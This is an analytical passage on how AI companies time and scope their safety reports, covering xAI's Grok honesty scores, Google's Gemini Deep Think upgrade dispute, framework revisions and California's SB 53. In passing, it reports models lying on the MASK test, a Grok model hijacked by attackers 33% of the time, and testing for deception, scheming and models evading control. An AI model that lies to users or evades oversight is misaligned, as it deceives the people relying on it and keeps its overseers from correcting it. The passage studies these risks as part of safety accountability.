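| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
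| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |
| Grok 4.5 | By 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) |
| Grok 4.6 | By 17 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, corrected 17 August | 1.9% (new grading) |

From Grok 4.1 onwards, xAI described each model in its report as already available but gave no launch date. The reports therefore don't establish whether it published them on release day. (xAI has also released Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, which appear in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.)

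Grok 4.1 only just passed, with a score of 49%. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, but the rate was still higher than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on the score is about 1.6 percentage points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

The report on Grok 4.20 was better about outside testing but did not name the testers. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI said it gave "third-party evaluators" an early version to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming. The model lied less than Grok 4 on the modified test, but attackers hijacked it 33% of the time. xAI made the model available through Google Cloud on 14 April (Google Cloud, *Grok 4.20*), a week after the date of the report, though consumers already had it by then.

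xAI had kept both numerical limits when it revised its framework in December 2025 to comply with California's new law, SB 53. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped them and no longer mentioned MASK. It did make a firmer promise about timing, describing safety evaluations as "a precondition for release of our models for public use". But it did not publish the level of risk at which a model would fail.

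Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called MASK "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI had also changed the grading so that a model no longer counted as lying when it was obviously playing a role. The correction is sensible, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may not be trying to deceive anyone. It also suggests that the original score was a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

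xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Readers can't check this, because the June framework contains no figures for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, for which xAI had given 15% as an example limit in February 2025.

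## When a new version or mode needs a fresh risk assessment

AI companies revise their models too often to repeat every dangerous-capability test each time. Google, for example, announced Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after the first customers got Gemini 4 Argon. The Seoul signatories set no rule for updates, so each company decides in its own safety framework which changes require a new assessment against its risk thresholds. OpenAI considers whether a release could plausibly reach a threshold, while Google mainly considers how much a model has improved since its last assessment.

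The hardest case for Google's rule came in February 2026, when Google released a large upgrade to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode without any new safety results. Google said at first that its November 2025 tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, but the upgrade ran on a newer model, which Google announced a week later.

### The upgrade of 12 February 2026

In Deep Think mode, Gemini uses more computing power on a question before answering it. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro had described the mode as an optional setting for complex problems. Google called the new version a "major upgrade" in its 12 February announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Subscribers to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, could use it that day. Google also invited selected researchers, engineers and businesses to try it through the API.

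The scores below come from Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles designed to be unlike anything in a model's training data.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 14.3% | 81.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 2512 | 3455 |
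| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The table somewhat overstates the upgrade's gains, because Google compared it with Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode and not with the previous Deep Think. But on ARC-AGI-2 the upgrade beat Claude Opus 4.6, the best competitor in Google's comparison, by about 16 points. It was clearly a frontier release under the Seoul definition. Calling it a mode and not a model doesn't help Google much, since the companies promised in paragraph I to assess risks before deploying a "model or system".

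Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a technical document issued with the upgrade, explains in some detail how Google marked the olympiad papers but contains nothing about safety. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He thought it would be "nuts" not to have one after such a jump in ability. He also worried that companies get scrutiny when they disclose risks but may get "a free pass" when they disclose nothing.

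The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's account for the group, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run extra safety tests and that these had shown the upgrade was safe to release.

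Google had corrected its first statement by the time Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the dispute in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. As he understood the new position, Google did not think the increase in ability triggered its framework, but it had run extra tests anyway and would share the results shortly. He was glad about the tests but called the delay, and the claim that the tests were optional, "unacceptable".

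Google's first answer had some basis, because the company had already tested Deep Think mode, though only on the earlier model. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro, Google held back the original Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google reported that its dangerous-capability tests in Deep Think mode gave results "consistent with" its original assessment.

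### Which model Deep Think ran on

Google answered this question on 19 February, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, mentioned the previous week's Deep Think update and called the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Willison concluded that the public had first encountered the 3.1 family through the Deep Think release. Google has since renamed the mode Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. The mode's product page describes it as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro" and lists the same scores that Google announced on 12 February.

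The spokesperson's first answer was therefore wrong, or at best very imprecise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data, so someone at Google could have thought of the two as one model. Google later adopted a similar definition. The glossary it added to its framework in April treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026).

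The November tests could not show what the new version was able to do, whatever Google called it. Most of the improvement came from the model, not the extra computing. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, 46 points above Gemini 3 Pro, while the upgraded Deep Think mode scored 53.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of tests, on which the new model scored significantly higher than Gemini 3 Pro while producing about the same amount of text.

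For a week, then, paying customers had a new frontier model while Google was referring people to its assessment of the old one.

### The rule in force at the time

Google was working under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published the previous September. Under the framework, Google assesses a new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and assesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google explained that after a material change, a model's risks may be different, or the company's reasons for accepting them may no longer hold.

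To find out whether a version has changed that much, Google runs general tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning. If these show a material change, it then runs the dangerous-capability tests. It had used this procedure for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers and some of Google's own experts had worked on a slightly earlier version of that model, so Google had to decide whether their results still held for the final one. It found no "material capability change" between the two, ran a few more tests on weapons risks as a precaution, and described all of this in its public safety report.

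Applied to Deep Think, the rule works like this:

1. **Was it a new frontier model?** Probably not, if Gemini 3.1 Pro is a revision of Gemini 3 Pro. The rule for later versions applies.
2. **Did it have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance?** Yes. It is hard to think of a sensible meaning of "material" that would exclude a rise from 14% to 82% on olympiad mathematics.
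3. **Did Google then have to repeat every test?** Not necessarily. Google wrote that it need not repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

Google's best defence under version 3.0 is to argue, based on the third step, that the November assessment was still appropriate. But Google would have needed some evidence about the new version to know that, and it published none on 12 February. Its reported position, that the increase did not trigger the framework at all, is hard to reconcile with the second step.

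This doesn't prove that Google skipped the assessment. A week later, it reported in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that it had done "a full evaluation", focusing on Deep Think mode. If it finished that evaluation before 12 February, it followed its own rule but disclosed the evaluation late. The card is dated only "February 2026" and doesn't say when the tests took place. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could settle the matter by publishing the test dates.

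The results were fairly reassuring. The model reached none of Google's critical levels and passed only the alert threshold for cyber attacks, which earlier Gemini models had already passed. It did improve in some of the areas Google monitors. Its average score on AI research tasks, adjusted for human performance, was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no previous model had solved consistently, though it was inconsistent on the others.

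Google gave these results in a table of less than two pages and referred readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail. Mowshowitz thought this was much better than nothing but a "very poor precedent" for a model that might be the best available.

### What changed in version 3.1

Google revised the rule two months after the dispute, in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. That version was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo.

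| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Assess for the first external release | Assess before the first external release |
| Later version | Assess again after a material improvement | Assess again after a material improvement, if Google also believes it could undermine the case for accepting the risks |
| Compared with | Not stated | The last version to have a full assessment |
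| Computing used in dangerous-capability tests | Not mentioned | An "appropriate" amount |
| Low-risk releases | No exemption in this part | Possible exemption |

The second condition for later versions is the important change. In version 3.1, the rule applies only if Google believes an improvement might undermine its earlier judgement, whereas in version 3.0 that concern was the reason for the rule.

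There is a decent argument for this. Models improve in many ways that have nothing to do with severe harm. A version that became much better at translation or at drawing animations would arguably have needed a new risk assessment under version 3.0, and testers could have spent that time on something more dangerous. (California's SB 53 also has to draw a line somewhere, and refers to "substantially modified" models.)

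Google has to judge how dangerous a new version might be before deciding whether to test how dangerous it is. As a partial solution, Google says it "may" run a lighter set of automated tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds, but does not commit to doing so. The words "we believe" also make Google's own opinion part of the criterion, which outsiders can dispute less easily than benchmark scores.

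Under the new rule, Deep Think would meet the first condition as easily as before. The second is more arguable. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, which is meant to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. A large further gain in programming ability would probably meet the condition, which requires only that the gain "could" undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google might reply that results on puzzles and contest problems are weak evidence about real attacks, and that lighter tests had shown the model to be safe. That would be close to the position Mowshowitz described in February, that a full assessment was not required but some extra testing was done.

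So version 3.1 suits Google's defence better than the version in force at the time. The published documents do not show that the dispute prompted the change, and Google did not draw attention to it. In Rijo's summary of the change log, the only item covering this part of the framework is "more detail on the risk management process". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found the new process easier to understand and did not mention the added condition. The reviewer objected that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

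In another change, Google now compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is a clear improvement, because a company that compared each version only with the previous one could release ten small updates, find each barely better than the one before, and end up with a very different model that nobody had assessed.

### The exemption for low-risk releases

In a footnote to version 3.1, Google allows itself to skip the assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as release to "a small number of trusted testers". Google's "appropriate governance function" has to decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the thresholds. For a critical threshold, that decision includes making a safety case.

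This is quite a sensible test, because it requires Google to assume that a model it has not yet assessed is very dangerous. A few dozen vetted testers under contract are unlikely to build a weapon even with such a model, but someone among the general public might.

A mass "experimental" release would therefore not fit the exemption. The exemption depends on the risk of the release, and Google's example is based on how many people get the model and how far Google trusts them. Neither depends on whether Google considers the model finished. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people it knew nothing about. If version 3.1 had applied then, Google could have used the exemption only by deciding that it was acceptable to give all of them a model that had reached a critical level.

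The Deep Think upgrade falls between the two cases. The selected researchers who got it through the API resemble trusted testers, but the AI Ultra subscribers don't, since anyone willing to pay could subscribe. Either way, Google attached the footnote to its rule for new models, not its rule for later versions, so it is not clear that the footnote covers an upgrade.

The first release of Gemini 4 Argon looks much more like what Google had in mind. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company withheld the model from the public at first. That would be a reasonable use of the exemption, although the published dates don't show whether Google needed the exemption or had already finished the assessment.

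The footnote's obvious weakness is that Google doesn't identify the "appropriate governance function". The Frontier Risk reviewer pointed out that the framework's new governance section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Computing spent per question

While people still believed that the Deep Think upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that Google's critics were focusing on the wrong issue. That belief turned out to be wrong, but his argument, which Mowshowitz quoted at length, still matters because it would change how companies test every model.

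Recent models can do better on a hard question by using more computing, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts in parallel and choose the best. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the computing used per question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces the chart. Its computing scale is logarithmic, so each further step required multiplying the amount used.

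If that is so, a model's ability depends on how much the user spends on running it, and a company that tests it cheaply will underestimate what a rich user could get out of it. Brown noted that companies wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before this technique was effective. He also argued that abilities "far beyond" Deep Think's were already available to anyone willing to build a system around an existing model and spend more on each question.

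Brown's solution was to test a model once at high spending, for example by asking how well it would do with $1,000 of computing and very good scaffolding (the software around a model that organises its attempts). Releasing a mode like Deep Think would then probably make little difference to safety, because the company would already know what the model could do with that much computing. Brown did acknowledge that a packaged mode makes good scaffolding easier for casual users to get.

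He later developed the proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, where he recommended plotting a model's performance against the computing it uses. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), the usual budget for a safety test is under $100, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million, more than 100,000 times as much. No company is likely to cover that gap by direct testing. The slides propose projecting the results to higher budgets instead, which seems necessary but would involve a good deal of guesswork.

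Mowshowitz replied that if Google's scaffolding was no better than what users could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with similar scaffolding when it first released the model, and its competitors should have done the same with theirs. If the scaffolding was appreciably better, he argued, it gave people something new and needed its own tests.

He also thought that Brown had understated the importance of the packaging. Much of the cost of using a lot of computing well comes from working out how to do it. A company that does that work, so that a user can make good use of $1,000 of computing for only $1,000, has made a dangerous ability available to people who could not have reached it before.

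Brown and Mowshowitz both want companies to test models at high spending from the start, but they disagree about whether that one test is enough. The answer seems to depend on whom a company is worried about. A government's hackers can build their own scaffolding, so Brown's single test would cover them fairly well. But Google defines its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the help a model gives to "low to medium resourced actors". A ready-made product makes the most difference to those actors, so on that threshold Mowshowitz has the better argument.

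Google moved some way towards Brown's view in version 3.1. It now seeks to use appropriate "inference compute", meaning the computing a model uses to answer, when it tests for dangerous abilities, but it did not say how much would be appropriate. In version 3.0 it had mentioned scaffolding and "other augmentations" but not computing.

In the cyber-attack tests described in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google took cost into account. Even with a lot of computing, it showed no sign of greater ability. Extra computing evidently doesn't help equally with every task, so a company can't work out how a new mode affects hacking from how it affects puzzle-solving.

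Brown's argument fails as a defence of Google in February, though, because even very expensive tests of Gemini 3 Pro would not have covered Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz made the same correction once he learned which model the upgrade ran on.

### How Google handled the previous Deep Think

Google had treated an earlier upgrade of this kind differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August 2025, seems to have accompanied the model's release, since Google wrote there that it was releasing the model with new safeguards. Google said it had run its full set of dangerous-capability tests because of "exceptional differences" between this model and the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had already assessed.

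Those differences were no more exceptional than the ones in February 2026. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 29 points on the 2025 mathematics olympiad. The February upgrade beat Gemini 3 Pro by 11 and 67 points on the same tests. Google could call the 2025 version more of a new model because of its additional training, but that description also fits Gemini 3.1 Pro.

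In its 2025 tests, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge about some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it could not yet rule out that the model had reached the critical level. It responded by adding safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and action against abusive accounts. By November, Google had finished its analysis and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Its earlier tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced no warning in this area, so Google would not have known to investigate if it had relied on them.

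## Whether the report must appear on release day

The Seoul signatories set no deadline for safety reports. The best rule is probably that a company should publish a short summary of its tests on the day it releases a model, and a full report within about a month. Most of the disputed releases would have broken this rule. Some companies published no test results at all, which is a bigger problem than publishing them late.

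### Testing, publishing and outside access

People who argue about late reports often don't distinguish between testing a model before release, publishing the results at release, and giving outsiders access before release. A company can do any of these without the others.

Testing before release protects the public most directly, because the company can still hold the model back. Giving outsiders early access lets people with less to gain from the launch judge the model too. Publishing the report at release lets everyone else judge the decision to launch while they are choosing whether to use the model, though it can't change that decision.

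By OpenAI's account, only the publication of its safety report on deep research was late. Google was late both in publishing its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in giving the model to UK AISI. Publishing the report on time would not have given UK AISI the model any sooner.

The distinction also affects what critics should ask for. One supporter of the parliamentarians' letter did not much mind that Google's report came a month late, but objected that the delay suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. Records showing when Google ran its tests would address that complaint better than a report published on time that left out the dates.

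### The case for release day

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI models with cars and planes in an interview with Nolan and Kahn. She argued that nobody would rush those to market and look into their safety later. Her comparison mainly supports testing before release. It also supports publication, because these models, unlike aircraft, did not need a regulator's approval, so a published report was the only check most people had.

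That check is most useful before a model spreads. A business can switch models easily in the first week, but much less easily once it has built a product around one. Large customers can run their own tests. Microsoft tested Grok 4 and warns customers on the model's page in its cloud catalogue that it found the model "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Few smaller customers could have found this out in July 2025, when xAI had published nothing.

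Timing matters even more when a company lets people download a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4. Anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't withdraw the model if a later report reveals a problem.

Researchers also use the results to judge how close AI is to causing severe harm. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author describe accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, but they couldn't check this against OpenAI's figures because the system card didn't cover Pro. They guessed that the best available model for some biology tasks had been in public use for about two months with no published safety tests.

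Commenters pointed out that a Pro version is probably the same model with more computing power. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that the ordinary version's results were "strong proxies" for Pro. But it ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the ordinary version was close to the "High" threshold and extra computing power could raise the score. Mahajan corrected the post and kept its recommendation that a small independent team quickly test the leading models after release. That would help, but the team would start only once the public had the model.

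A late report also leaves doubt about whether the company tested the model before releasing it, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Publishing the report on release day shows that the company had results by then.

The last argument is that delaying a report can give a company a competitive advantage. The company can launch sooner and keep bad news out of the launch coverage, while a competitor that publishes on time has to answer questions about its own findings. The advantage on any one release is probably small, but Wachter thought that pressure to be first was already lowering safety standards across the industry. If delay carries no penalty, companies that publish on time have less reason to keep doing so.

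### The case for a grace period

One participant in the debate over the parliamentarians' letter preferred a deadline of "within a month" to "by release". They expected a release-day deadline to make companies rush their tests and force safety staff to prioritise badly.

The Seoul commitments weaken the objection that a release-day deadline would rush safety tests. Companies promised to assess a model before deploying it, so the results should exist by release day and only the writing should remain. If the deadline would cut the tests short, the company was planning to release the model before finishing them. It could postpone the launch instead, though competition makes that unlikely.

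The argument about staff is stronger. The people who test a model may also have to improve its safeguards and write the report, and in the week before a launch the safeguards should come first. A long report can take weeks to write and check, and a hurried one may contain mistakes. Even xAI's model card for Grok 4, published six weeks after the model's release, misdescribed the language tests.

Some purposes of a report don't depend on the exact day it appears. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI wrote that transparency helps developers coordinate their safety work and governments pass sensible laws. A legislator loses little by reading the report in August instead of July, but someone deciding in July whether to use the model has to decide without it.

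But a grace period needs a deadline. Google planned to publish one full technical report per model family but set no date. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who had criticised Google's first card, worried that under this plan Google might not publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

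A model may also never reach its production launch. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's own list, includes no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote. If a report is due only when a company declares a model finished, the company may never owe one for that model.

Publishing a summary on release day and the full report later would address most concerns on both sides. The summary could list the tests and their dates, the results against each threshold, and which outsiders had access and when. Google's short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close, but it lacks the test dates and the outsiders' names, which would take little time to add.

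### Models used inside the company

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had defended Google on the question of dates, objected to tying reports to public releases at all. He thought most of the danger comes from internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model, often before the public can. On this view, a report on release day is already late, because by then someone could have stolen the model, or the model could have acted against its developers' intentions while working on their software.

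Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The public first got access in June, to Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. A rule that applied only to public releases would have required no report on Mythos while Anthropic restricted access to it.

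One reply to Stein-Perlman was that transparency about public releases is better than nothing, and that critics have more influence over public releases because companies have made promises about them. Another option raised in the same debate is for a company to test its most powerful model at least every four months, whether or not it releases anything. The Future of Life Institute makes a stricter recommendation, that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

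A fixed schedule would cover models that a company never releases, but it could miss a release that falls just after a test. Release also adds a risk, because the public can misuse a model only once they have access to it. So Stein-Perlman's argument supports adding a rule for internal use while keeping the one for public releases.

### How late the reports were

The table counts days from when a model first became available to any subscribers, developers or members of the public. The last three rows are models whose reports came out on time, included for comparison.

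| Model | Released | Days to first safety report | Days to first dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 | 34 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 4 at most | No figures published |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No report | No results |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 7 | 7 |
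| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 4's release date in the table comes from ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, part of a database of companies' policies. Meta's report was out by 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn mentioned criticism of it. The table omits OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, which opened 30 days after GPT-4.1's release, because it is a page of selected scores. Google DeepMind's list has no separate card for the Deep Think upgrade, so the table counts the days to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which the list dates to 19 February, a week after the upgrade's release. That card was on time for Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, which Google launched the same day, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

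Under a one-month limit, the reports for deep research and the Deep Think upgrade would have been on time, as would Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The Grok 4 report and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous-capability results would still have been late. OpenAI would have missed any deadline for GPT-4.1, if the rule covered that model at all.

Some reports appeared on release day, which suggests that the late ones were mostly a matter of choice. OpenAI dated the GPT-4.5 card 27 February 2025, the day it released the model and two days after the overdue card for deep research. It called GPT-4.5 a "research preview", so even an unfinished model can evidently have a report on its first day. But companies don't always take the same care with every version. The punctual card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day.

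These figures can't show how often companies are late. The first six releases are in the table because people complained about them. A fair estimate would need to include every frontier release over a period, even those nobody discussed.

### Llama 4's report

Meta published far sooner than Google or xAI but disclosed much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven companies had published about a leading model by July 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about 14 pages when printed, with two on safety tests and one on the most severe risks.

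Meta reported that it had used expert-designed tests and red-teaming to assess Llama 4 for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but gave no results. It also wrote that it had evaluated whether the model could automate cyber attacks and find and exploit security flaws, but did not say how well the model did. The comparison found nothing from Meta on whether the model could speed up AI research or deceive its overseers.

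Readers of Meta's card could learn which dangers the company had considered but not what it had found. Grok 4's report took more than ten times as long but at least included scores that outsiders could examine. Meta would have complied with a release-day rule that didn't specify the report's contents, while xAI would have violated it.

The same comparison gives some idea of how common empty reports were. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published numerical results on dangerous capabilities. Meta had only described its tests. For the other three models, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 and Zhipu's GLM-4, the institute found no reported dangerous-capability tests at all. (xAI and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek had not.)

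Length does not guarantee quality either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the card overstated how much readers could verify and understated how serious some safety setbacks were. It found similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed.

### What the scorecards measured

Three assessments of whether companies keep their promises cover many more companies than the table, but none gives the number of days between a model's release and its report.

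**The Seoul Commitment Tracker** addresses the promises at issue most directly. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later questioned Google about Deep Think, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had published a safety framework by 10 February 2025 and how good it was. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It found vague risk thresholds even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

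The missing frameworks are easy to verify, but the grades also reflect the group's opinion of the documents, and the tracker's creator advised people not to take the grades too seriously. The tracker is good evidence that many companies missed the one deadline in the Seoul text. It provides little evidence about safety reports for particular models, because the group published its findings before most of the disputed releases.

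The position later improved somewhat, and by December 2025 twelve signatories were on METR's list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six of the other eight as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are harder to classify because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists these documents without endorsing them.

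The peer-reviewed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2023 White House commitments, not the Seoul ones. It scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, using only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every question separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

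The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. xAI isn't included because it had not signed these commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Even OpenAI lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

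The study has the clearest method of the three, and other researchers can check its scores because it gives the evidence for each one. But a zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They also gave the same credit for a document whether it appeared on release day or months later. Since they stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, Google's high score does not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro.

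**The AI Safety Index** is the most recent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

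| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant, because it covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. Google got the same letter grade on it as Anthropic and OpenAI, although the institute names OpenAI as the leader. Meta and xAI were well behind. This supports Stein-Perlman's complaint that the British campaign had not targeted the worst company.

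The overall grades are less useful for this dispute because they also cover military work, user privacy and whistleblower protection, and one indicator is whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey. Outsiders can't check how the panel reached a C or a D, because each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The institute and some of its experts also have their own positions. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The panel included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whose colleague Nathan Calvin had criticised Google for releasing the Deep Think upgrade without a card. These positions don't make the grades wrong, but the grades are the judgements of people who mostly want companies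 to do more.

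## What the law now requires when a model is released

California and the European Union have answered most of the questions that the Seoul signatories left open. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a frontier model, even if it calls the model experimental. In the EU, the detailed report goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary. Both sets of rules depend heavily on how much computing power a company used to train the model, and companies rarely disclose that figure. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year fell below California's computing threshold. The UK has no equivalent law.

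### The duty to report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They wanted a law because not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must produce a basic report on each frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must report on severe risks, and only they can be fined for missing reports. According to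 an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers added the lighter report for smaller companies while amending the bill.

A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition has no exception for free, experimental or preview versions. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so sending a model to UK AISI for testing would not count as deployment.

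The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so there is no grace period. The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Lawmakers did not define a substantial modification, but each large developer has to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. This gives some legal force to a company's own rule on updates, such as Google's. A company can set itself an easy test, but it has to publish the test and follow it.

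A large developer's report must summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved; and
- any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Most scores on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub would not meet this requirement.

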